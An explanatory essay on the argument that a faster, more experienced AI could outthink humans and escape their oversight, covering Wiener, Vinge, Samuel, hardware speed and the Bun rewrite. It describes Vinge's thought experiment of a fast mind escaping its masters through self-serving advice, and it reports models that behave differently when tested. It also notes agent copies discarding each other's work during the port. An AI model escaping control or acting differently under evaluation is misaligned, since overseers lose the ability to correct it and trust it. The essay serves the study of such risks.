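# The argument from time and experience: human cognitive limits and a faster, more experienced artificial mind

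## The argument and where it came from

Proponents of the argument from time and experience hold that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to do centuries of thinking and practice in a few days would outmatch humans in reasoning and strategy, and that humans could not reliably oversee it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have put forward parts of this argument since the early 1950s, and it still comes up in debates about whether people could keep control of very capable AI.

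Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison between two negotiators. Suppose a competent negotiator with twenty years' experience faces someone who has negotiated for a thousand years, remembers all of it, and can think for a month between sentences. Most people would bet on the older negotiator, even without assuming any greater natural talent. That negotiator has a thousand years of practice and a great deal of time to think about the current deal, and could have either advantage without the other.

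Superintelligence, in these debates, means a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every cognitive field. The argument tries to show how a mind that starts out no better than a human one could, with enough time and practice, become superintelligent or at least improve enough to matter. An agent is anything that pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again, such as a chess player or a program that books a flight by navigating websites. Developers build most of today's general-purpose AI agents around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training enables the model to answer questions, write software and operate other programs.

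Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. A computer tries the model on examples or tasks, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt comes out slightly better. Running a model means applying the finished weights to a new request, usually without changing them. An AI system therefore gets the veteran's two advantages at different stages. Most of its practice comes in training, before any customer uses it, and its time to think about a particular case comes while it runs.

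The capability gap is the difference in performance between an AI system and the humans, or weaker systems, that deal with it. Oversight is the human work of understanding and judging what an AI system does, and correcting or stopping it if necessary.

### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs six claims:

1. An AI could do far more thinking than a human in the same calendar time.
2. More experience yields better reasoning and strategy.
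3. Extra thinking can make up for, or go beyond, limits in the quality of thought.
4. Waiting for the outside world would not cancel the gain.
5. Better reasoning would prevail over human numbers, resources and tools.
6. Humans could not reliably oversee such an agent.

Experience here means past attempts and observations whose outcomes the agent has learned from. A thousand years in an empty room would not count, so premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Premise 3 matters most if the machine thinks quickly but badly, and less if it already thinks as well as an able human. Premise 4 is about experiments, deliveries and other people's replies, which do not speed up just because one party thinks faster.

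Premise 5 moves from minds to outcomes, and someone might accept all the earlier premises and still doubt that cleverness beats military or financial power. The claim about oversight is partly independent of premise 5. An auditor may be unable to follow a company's books and still have the power to close the company, and a person can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it every time.

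### Turing, Wiener and Vinge

The British mathematician Alan Turing presented an early version of the argument on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, where he considered what would follow if people managed to build thinking machines. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) pointed out that such machines would not die and could converse with each other to "sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, a novel by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler about machines coming to dominate humans.

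Both of Turing's remarks concern how experience accumulates. When a human expert dies, most of what they learned over a lifetime of practice is lost, whereas a machine that does not die can keep adding to what it has learned. Machines that talk to each other can also practise at any hour with partners that improve as they do. This is a reason to expect machines to become skilled, but Turing went straight from there to machines taking control, without explaining how their intelligence would overcome human resources or why they would use it that way.

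Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a much fuller statement of the argument in a lecture of December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He opposed the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but denied that they would understand it in time. Machines already worked faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks. A machine no more intelligent than its operator could therefore finish a job long before the operator understood its method, when criticism would be too late to prevent anything.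 Wiener concluded that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance. Otherwise, he argued, the slowness of human action may nullify human control, much as a driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it.

Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Control requires information as well as the power to act. Even with an off switch that works perfectly, an operator who cannot match the pace at which the machine handles incoming data may not know when to use the switch until it is too late. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in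 that factory thinks quickly, but the example fits Wiener's later remark that the trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. The case for premise 6 therefore does not depend on extreme speed or on the machine being cleverer than its owner.

Wiener's argument about experience began with an objection to the mathematical theory of games. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had built that theory on the assumption that each player prepares for the opponent's best possible reply, and Wiener thought real commanders do not do this. Admiral Nelson knew from the record how inexperienced the continental navies were compared with the British fleet, and that knowledge let him fight boldly enough to drive them off the seas. If he had assumed that his enemies would make no mistakes, he would have faced a long, indecisive war that he might have lost.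 Napoleon likewise counted on the rigidity of the Austrian general Wurmser.

Wiener went on to describe levels of judgment in chess. A player chooses tactics, then strategy, then weighs the general considerations behind the strategy, then judges how much of the past is still relevant. Each level requires the study of a much larger past than the one before. If Wiener was right, a player able to absorb a longer record gains most in high-level judgment, where people tend to think experience counts. Nelson, however, had a powerful fleet, so his example is evidence that experience matters between forces able to fight each other. It doesn't show whether experience could make up for having no fleet.

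Wiener's evidence from machines was an IBM program that learned to play checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to such things as pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could play markedly better than the person who had programmed it. He inferred that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. This inference conflates being outplayed with losing control, since the programmer could still turn off the computer even when he could no longer beat the program or foresee its next move. The result also came from a closed game with a clear winner, and even there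 the program was clumsy in the endgame. Chess programs of the day played like fair amateurs, and friends of Wiener's who worked on them guessed that master-level play was 10 to 25 years off.

Wiener expected people to use learning machines to program the pushing of the nuclear button, and this was the case he feared. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a historian's account of the period, explains why time had become so pressing. With bombers, a president had two or three hours before the point of no return, but missiles allowed only a few minutes and could not be recalled. The machines could not learn from actual nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for scoring the game differed from what the country really wanted, a machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. Wiener's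 warning is also about the supply of experience, since an agent that cannot practice the real task becomes expert in whatever substitute its makers provide.

Wiener supported the claim that intellect can prevail over power with one image, a clever Greek philosopher owned as a slave by a less intelligent Roman. The slave, he wrote, "must have dominated the actions of his master" more often than he obeyed him. This was a presumption, since Wiener cited no particular slave. He rated the human brain well above the machines of 1960 in the higher areas of logic, because it can reorganise itself. He expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

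The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made speed central to the argument. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied with a thought experiment in which the reader is locked up at home, with only a thin channel of data to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the masters do about half a minute of thinking in a year of the prisoner's time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape within some years of the prisoner's own time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the version for a NASA-sponsored symposium that year, the prisoner gives the masters helpful advice that also happens to set the prisoner free. The escape then depends on the masters acting on advice whose consequences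 they have not worked out.

The ratio is also a disadvantage for the prisoner, who waits nearly two years for a reply that takes the masters one minute. Evidence about the masters arrives at their pace, and years of thought about a few seconds of it may not be worth much. Vinge did not consider speed the most important form of superintelligence. He called it "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

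### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, had written the program that beat its programmer, and in September 1960 he published a refutation of Wiener in the same journal. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

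Samuel accepted much of the argument from time and experience. His program learned from practice, and American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it sometimes played against itself. One routine stored past positions and their outcomes, and another improved the way the program appraised positions, according to Burck (1964) in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article that reports Samuel's views at length. Samuel attributed his own defeats to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it make in a few seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. This is very close to premise 1, but limited to checkers. In comments on Wiener that he drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) credited the computer with a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain. Vinge would choose the same ratio, though performing electronic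 operations a million times faster is not the same as thinking a million times faster. Samuel still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", but the two men disagreed far more about will and purpose than about ability.

Part of Samuel's case no longer holds, because it assumed that people specify in advance what a machine is to do, or at least the rules for working it out. Developers of a language model write the training program, choose the data and decide what counts as a good answer. But they do not write the rules the model uses to answer, and they have only a limited ability to work out those rules from the weights afterwards. Samuel was right that no magic is involved, since everything the model does has a cause in what people put in, but it no longer follows that somebody intended the result or could have predicted it. For example, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts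 Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This does not prove that the models have a will, but it is hard to describe the behaviour as carrying out an intention that a programmer specified.

Samuel allowed one apparent exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of them. Burck reports that he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. Samuel also believed that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the machine will show, so control would grow along with understanding.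 Language models are artificial neural networks, distant relatives of the Perceptron, an early device that got better at recognising letters by strengthening its connections after successful responses. Their builders did not have to copy the brain or understand in detail how the finished network works. Samuel's reason for dismissing the exception therefore no longer holds, and neither does his assurance that the makers would necessarily stay in control.

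Samuel's central claim holds up better. Neither speed nor skill amounts to a will, and a system that makes a million checkers moves a second has no wish to do anything else. But the claim was an incomplete answer to Wiener, because much of what Wiener feared requires no will. The bottle factory and the war machine both do exactly what people told them to do. When people use a machine too fast to interrupt, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Even if the intentions are the programmer's, as Samuel assured readers, the machine can still do harm if the programmer has stated them badly.

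### The missing premise about aims

All six premises concern ability. Even if the agent thinks far faster than any human, has learned from vastly more practice, would win any contest it entered, and works beyond the reach of human checking, nothing follows about what it would do. It might use its advantage for medical research or routine paperwork. To show that the agent is dangerous, the argument needs a further premise, roughly that the agent would pursue aims whose fulfilment harms people. This could be true for several reasons. People might state a purpose badly, as in Wiener's examples; training might produce aims that nobody chose; or the agent might faithfully serve a person who means harm. These possibilities call for different evidence, and the first and third are compatible with everything Samuel said about machines.

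The early authors mostly assumed this premise. Vinge's prisoner tries to escape because a reader in the prisoner's place would want to. The statistician I. J. Good, whose description of an "ultraintelligent machine" Vinge quotes, was more careful. Good called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is about the machine's aims, and superior intellect neither guarantees it nor rules it out.

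Wiener came closest to deriving aims from ability when he claimed that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. His example, the Greek philosopher bought by a Roman, does not support that conclusion. The philosopher had wishes of his own before he was bought, and his intelligence gave him the means to act on them, but whether a machine has any such wishes is the question in dispute. Vinge argued instead that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous design. His argument depends on the builders' motives, which can at least be observed, but it assumes that safety always reduces ability. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener also traced the danger to people. He said there was definitely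 a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and called it "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning that people did not trouble to learn what machines could and could not do.

The premise about oversight also affects how much the premise about aims matters. If people can follow what an agent does and stop it in time, they can notice and correct bad aims, so a mistake in stating its purpose need not be fatal. Without that oversight, they have to get the aims right beforehand, with little chance to learn from a failure.

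## How much faster an AI could think

Premise 1 says that an AI could do far more thinking than a human in the same calendar time. Subjective time is the amount of thinking an agent gets done, measured by how long a human would need for the same amount. A speedup factor connects it to the calendar:

subjective time = speedup factor × calendar time

At a speedup factor of 100, an agent does 100 days of human thinking in one day. Dividing the human thinking time by the factor gives the calendar time the agent needs.

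| Speedup factor | Calendar time for one subjective year | Calendar time for a subjective millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.65 days | 10 years |
| 10,000 | about 53 minutes | about 5 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | about 8.8 hours |

People who make the argument usually claim that an AI could do centuries of thinking in a few days, which would require it to think tens of thousands of times faster than a human. To do a month of thinking during a three-second pause in a negotiation, it would have to think nearly a million times faster. Proponents have therefore looked for reasons to expect very large speedups, and most start by comparing brain cells with electronics.

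### Neurons and transistors

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. An ordinary computer processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals also travel faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at about 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast. The firing rate limits how soon one step of a computation can follow another, and the signal speed limits how far apart the parts of a mind can be and still work closely together.

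The philosopher Nick Bostrom described what such speedups would mean in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom considers a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to think as its owner does. Running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also says that a mind running 10,000 times faster could watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes just under half a second, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter. He calls this kind of mind a speed superintelligence, one of the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes.

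Another use of the hardware comparison likens humans to plants. The speaker plays a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, who hardly seem to move, and then asks the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than people do. The systems would live through ten million subjective years, and the humans around them would seem as still as shrubs. Viewers disagree about whether the film slows people down by a factor of 100 or only about 26, but both factors are far below ten million and already make people look almost motionless. The speaker also assumes that the systems' actions would speed up along with their thoughts, although their lorries and laboratories would still run at the ordinary pace.

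Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, give a more careful calculation in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They note that transistors, the tiny switches in a processor, can flip billions of times a second, and they estimate that the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. A transistor can therefore flip at least ten million times for each firing. Even if the work of one firing took a thousand flips, one after another, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster than the brain.

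Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a rough lower bound on what physics allows and do not claim that anyone has built such a machine. Their thousand flips cover passing on a signal, but not the process that determines whether a neuron fires. They concede that scientists have no agreed figure for that process, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than a thousand flips. They also describe a simpler device, with fixed circuits that determine which neurons fire next. It would run at the full speed of its transistors, but it probably could not do what a brain does. It also could not learn, so it would not help someone who also wants to defend premise 2, which is about learning from experience.

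### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

The main objection is that each processor cycle does very little work, so a step of thought takes a great many of them. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the figures for Nvidia's A100, a chip that developers used to run earlier generations of language models. A language model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes numbers through perhaps 100 layers, each of which must wait for the one before it. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers.

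| Operation on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle at 1.41 billion a second | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reaching the nearest store of memory | about 21 nanoseconds | about 30 |
| The quickest possible matrix multiplication | about 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | about 100 microseconds | about 140,000 |
| One token, at 200 multiplications in sequence | about 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

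At 20 milliseconds per token (part of a word), the model writes 50 tokens a second, which the essay describes as not far from human reading speed. In those 20 milliseconds, a neuron can fire four times, while the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times, or about seven million times per firing.

This comparison may slightly understate the chip's relative speed, because the brain also needs many rounds of firing to produce a word. Counted in layers, the A100 does about 10,000 successive multiplications a second, 50 times a neuron's 200 firings. But nobody knows how much of a layer's work one round of firing does, so neither the factor of 50 nor the earlier figure of seven million measures thinking speed.

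Raising the clock rate would not help much, because the chip spends so much of its time moving the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and it has to do this again for each new token. A larger model usually has more weights to move and often more layers to pass through, so developers can gain speed by making the model smaller, with some loss of quality. Heat is also a limit, since the H100, the A100's successor, draws 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20, and a cooling system has to remove all the resulting heat.

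These facts depend on how people build and run models today, and different hardware could change them. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to the essay that a designer could give every connection in a network its own circuit, instead of sharing a few hundred thousand circuits among billions of connections. He estimated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The essay's defender answered that a single chip with as many circuits as the brain has connections would be more than a kilometre across, so even light could not cross it fast enough to sustain that speed. The engineer proposed spreading the circuits over thousands of smaller chips, and they did not settle the question. But even the engineer thought nobody would build the machine, because slower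 systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and electricity.

Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be right about the speeds physics allows, and the essay may be right about the speeds of existing machines. In the near term, the speeds of existing machines matter more to the argument from time and experience, because an agent's advantage depends on how fast people actually run it.

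Some defenders of the argument drop the claim that an AI could think millions of times faster than a human and reply that a factor of 100 would be enough. For many purposes they are right. A manager who reviews such an agent's work once a week would have almost two years of thinking to review each time, and the agent would do more than six months of it over a weekend. The gain is smaller during a live negotiation, where a three-second pause gives the agent only five minutes to think. The argument still works at a factor of 100, but its proponents can no longer claim that an AI would do centuries of thinking in days, because a single century would take a full calendar year.

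### One fast mind or many copies

A company that cannot make one AI system think faster can often run more of them. A team of 1,000 researchers working for one day puts in as many researcher-days as one researcher working for 1,000 days. If the job is to read 1,000 unrelated reports and mark the ones that mention a certain chemical, the team can finish it in that day. But on a proof in which each day's work starts from the previous day's result, the team makes only one day's progress, because 999 of its members have nothing to do.

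Serial thinking is thought of this second kind, in which each step uses the result of the last. Parallel copies, many instances of one AI system working at the same time, increase the total amount of thinking but don't shorten a serial chain. Most real projects include both serial work and work that can be divided. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 days are serial and the team can divide the other 900 freely. With 1,000 workers, the project takes just under 101 days, and adding another million would save less than a day. A single agent with a speedup factor of 1,000 would finish in a day whatever the mix.

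Forecasts of rapid AI progress often rely on running many copies of an AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 report *Situational Awareness* that a few more years of growth in computing capacity would allow as many as 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers to run at once. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he thought people could possibly speed up these researchers too, and that the researchers might achieve a decade of AI progress in a year. A hundred million researchers do about 270,000 researcher-years of work each day. But unless they are also faster, an idea that takes one of them a year of connected thought still takes a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast may hold if AI research divides well into separate experiments, but it gives much less support to the idea of a single mind with a thousand years of experience.

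### How fast current models are

A model's writing speed is the easiest part of its thinking to measure. In late October 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 97 tokens a second and GPT-6 Astra at 79, both at their highest effort settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 83. These models were among the most capable on the list, and their speeds were less than twice the 50 tokens a second that the clock-speed essay calculated for a much older chip. The fastest model, Celeris-1, wrote 1,663 tokens a second, but the ranking has no intelligence score for it.

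Measured speeds also vary from month to month. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* had listed Astra at 54 tokens a second at the same setting. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model, or fewer customers may have been sharing the hardware.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), collects measurements of how fast people take in and give out information. It gives typing and narration speeds in words per minute, and its reading rates can be converted to words using the same assumptions it makes for typing. Tokens are harder to convert to words. The discussion under the clock-speed essay takes 50 tokens as roughly 20 words, but a common rule of thumb, three quarters of a word per token, gives almost twice as many, so the table shows both conversions.

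| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing by an advanced typist | 120 |
| Spoken narration | 160 |
| Reading English | about 340 to 540 |
| A leading model at 80 tokens a second | about 1,900 to 3,600 |
| Celeris-1 at 1,663 tokens a second | about 40,000 to 75,000 |

A leading model thus writes about 12 to 22 times as fast as a person speaks, and roughly 4 to 11 times as fast as a person reads. A speedup of 10 or 20 times is useful, but far smaller than the speedups Bostrom wrote about.

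Writing speed also doesn't include the wait before an answer starts. Many current models first write a long stretch of reasoning that the user may not see. On the Artificial Analysis ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 took 644 seconds to begin its answer at maximum effort and less than five seconds at low effort. Longer inputs can also add to the wait. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested four 2026 models with reasoning switched off and found that the time to the first token grew with the length of the input. For the two GPT-5.6 models, each extra stretch of text added more time than the last. An agent that rereads a record of its past before every decision will therefore slow down as the record grows.

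Zheng and Meister's best-known figure is that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. They calculate the rate for an advanced typist, who types two words a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Other activities give similar rates. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, after a few seconds' inspection, take in about 12 bits a second, and memory champions who learn the order of a pack of cards take in about 18. Some measurements are higher, including 39 for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

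By the same method, a model writing 80 tokens a second produces about 160 to 300 bits a second. The resulting factor of 16 to 30 only restates the comparison with typing in other units, so it is not a second piece of evidence.

The figure of 10 bits a second measures a person's behaviour, not how fast the brain thinks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second, so in typing it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, and that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about 10, as much as the behaviour of the whole person. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious control of movement would give a far higher rate.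 A person can also think a great deal while producing little output. A chess player who considers her position for twenty minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves produces about five bits in 1,200 seconds.

Subjective time depends on how long a human would need for the same thinking, so the best evidence about an AI's speed comes from whole tasks for which someone can estimate how long a human would take.

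### The Bun port

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he was the only engineer on the translation and finished it in 11 days by running about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was writing about his own employer's product.

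Doing three engineer-years of work in 11 days is a speedup of almost exactly 100, the factor that defenders of the argument say would be enough. It comes mainly from running many copies day and night, and very little of it seems to come from faster thought. Three engineers work perhaps 6,000 hours in a year, and 11 days contain 264 hours, so the copies together did the work of about 23 engineers working without a break. If all 64 copies ran throughout, each did about a third as much per hour as an engineer. That estimate is probably too low, since 64 was the peak and most of the copies were reviewing or correcting other copies' work.

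The token count fits this reading. Sumner reports 690 million output tokens, or about 726 a second over the 11 days. Split among 64 copies, that is about 11 a second each, much slower than comparable Claude models write. At least some of the copies must have spent much of the time waiting or idle. Sumner mentions one cause, a hard disk so overloaded that a single slow search could freeze it for minutes.

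The port also shows which stages of a large job divide well. Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, tried them on three files, and then started the copies on all 1,448. Two minutes later one copy used a command that set aside the others' unfinished changes, and another soon discarded work altogether. After Sumner banned such commands and split the copies into four groups, they wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts the main translation at about two days. None of the code worked at that point. Fixing some 16,000 compilation errors took about 12 more hours, and getting Bun's tests to pass took about five more days. A copy can translate one file without waiting for the others, but many faults show up only when the pieces run together, and some appear only after someone has fixed an earlier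 one.

Gergely attributes the result to an engineer who knew the code very well, exceptionally thorough tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing whether it would work. At Anthropic's public prices, it would have cost about $165,000. The tests matter most for judging the speed, because the copies could use them to check at once whether a change had worked. A strategist cannot run a similar test overnight to find out whether an alliance was wise.

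Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, doubts that the job was really finished. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that, he says, nobody had reviewed. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself and checked that the reviewing copies were catching mistakes. He also lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. When he published his report on 8 July, the new version was still available only as a test release. If the time until then is counted, the factor falls from about 100 to about 17, although a human team would also have had repairs to make after its year. Kelley had not thought the technology was ready, but he accepts that Sumner pulled it off.

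### What time horizons measure

The time horizon, another measure that people sometimes cite as evidence that AI systems are getting faster, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long they take the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of eight hours has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, whether the model itself takes ten minutes or three days.

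Calculating a speedup factor from such a test would also require timing the model. If the model took 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person eight hours, its speedup factor on that task would be 24. A longer horizon means that models can complete longer tasks, but they may be no faster, and a newer model could even be slower if it spends more time checking its work.

The horizon limits how useful speed is. An agent with a speedup factor of 1,000 that usually fails at tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day would reach that limit in about half a minute. Running it for another week would not by itself produce the results of two decades' thought. Sumner avoided this problem by cutting the port into thousands of small tasks and having other copies check each one. His 11-day port is good evidence that many copies can do several years of divisible work in a fortnight,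 but it provides very little evidence about whether one copy could follow a single line of thought for a year.

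## What experience adds to human judgment

A fast agent has more time to practise, but that only helps if practice makes it better, as premise 2 claims. People are the only long-lived reasoners anyone can study, and few have worked at one thing for more than fifty years.

"Older and more experienced" can mean that more time has passed, that someone has made more attempts, that they had better feedback on how their judgments or actions turned out, or that they remember more of what they learned. The warden of a quiet volcano can serve for forty years without seeing an eruption. A judge may sentence thousands of people and seldom hear what became of them. A pianist who gave up at thirty had plenty of practice and good teachers, but has since lost much of the skill. The thousand-year negotiator has all four advantages by assumption, which is partly why the comparison is so persuasive. An AI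 could easily have some without the others, such as a vast number of attempts with poor feedback.

### How skill grows with practice

Psychologists have measured practice most closely on short tasks that people repeat many times. The time a task takes usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The traditional description is the power law of practice, which *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* gives in this form:

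T = A + B × N^(−C)

T is the time the task takes on attempt number N. A is the minimum time, which no amount of practice can beat. B is how far above that minimum the learner starts, and C sets how quickly the gap closes.

Suppose the negotiator checks 50 draft contracts a year, the first one takes 100 minutes, and C is 0.5. The negotiator would check 1,000 contracts in twenty years and 50,000 in a thousand years.

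| Attempts | Minutes with no floor | Minutes with a floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |
| 1,000 (twenty years) | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| 50,000 (a thousand years) | 0.4 | 10.4 |

If the time per contract has no lower limit, the extra 980 years make the negotiator seven times as fast, but if it can't fall below ten minutes, they save about two and a half minutes per contract. The value of very long experience therefore depends on how close someone already gets to that limit in an ordinary career.

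Real learners can make most of their gains very early. Bagayoko (2010) reproduces times for a problem-solving task from a 1981 paper by Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, who made the power law well known. By the twentieth attempt, the task took about a tenth of the original time. Two thirds of that saving came with the second attempt, and the twentieth took only 2% less time than the nineteenth.

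The power law may even overstate the gains from long practice. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues explain that the law came partly from averaging many learners, and that an exponential curve describes individual learners better. On an exponential curve, each round of practice yields the same fraction of the remaining improvement. *Playing off the curve*, a study of tournament chess players, gives the example of a player who starts at 1,000 rating points, will end up at 1,500, and each year gains about 20% of the remaining points. That player gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. After twenty years, fewer than six points remain to be gained, even with another 980 years of the same practice.

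However, the player may have reached only the limit of one method, and a new method may have a higher limit. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 individual learning curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. Several curves joined end to end fitted the data better than a single smooth curve. At each join, performance typically dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, as would be expected if people had switched from a familiar method to a better one. A very long-lived learner would have time for many such changes, though nobody knows how many better methods there are to find in a skill like negotiation.

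### What chess masters remember

Experiments with chess players suggest some of what people gain from this practice. In the early 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters recalled positions from real games far better than weaker players did. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, most of the masters' advantage disappeared, so better general memory could not explain it.

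Chase and Simon proposed that players store positions in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they remember as single items. According to *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, they thought that masters and novices both hold roughly seven items in short-term memory, but that each of a master's items covers more pieces. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report Chase and Simon's estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them. Some patterns also remind a master of the kind of move that tends to work, so the master can find a good move without calculating every possibility.

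Later research changed the result slightly. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from many fields and found that expertise correlates moderately with recall even when the material is random. This fits the theory, since any random arrangement will contain a few small chunks by chance.

If expertise consists largely of stored patterns, it should be narrow, as it is in chess. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Merim Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in particular openings, the first moves of a game. These players remembered positions and solved problems much better in their own openings than in openings they did not play. The difference was so large that a grandmaster would play unfamiliar openings only at the level of a master,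 one rank lower. A thousand years of buying grain might therefore help a negotiator with an arms treaty less than we would expect from so much experience.

### How much practice explains

The Swedish psychologist K. Anders Ericsson made the strongest case for practice. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised alone since childhood. By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good violinists about 7,800, and the least accomplished about 4,600. Ericsson argued that differences in skill between people come largely from deliberate practice, his term for activity designed specifically to improve performance. If he was right, an agent with a hundred times more deliberate practice should perform far better than everyone else.

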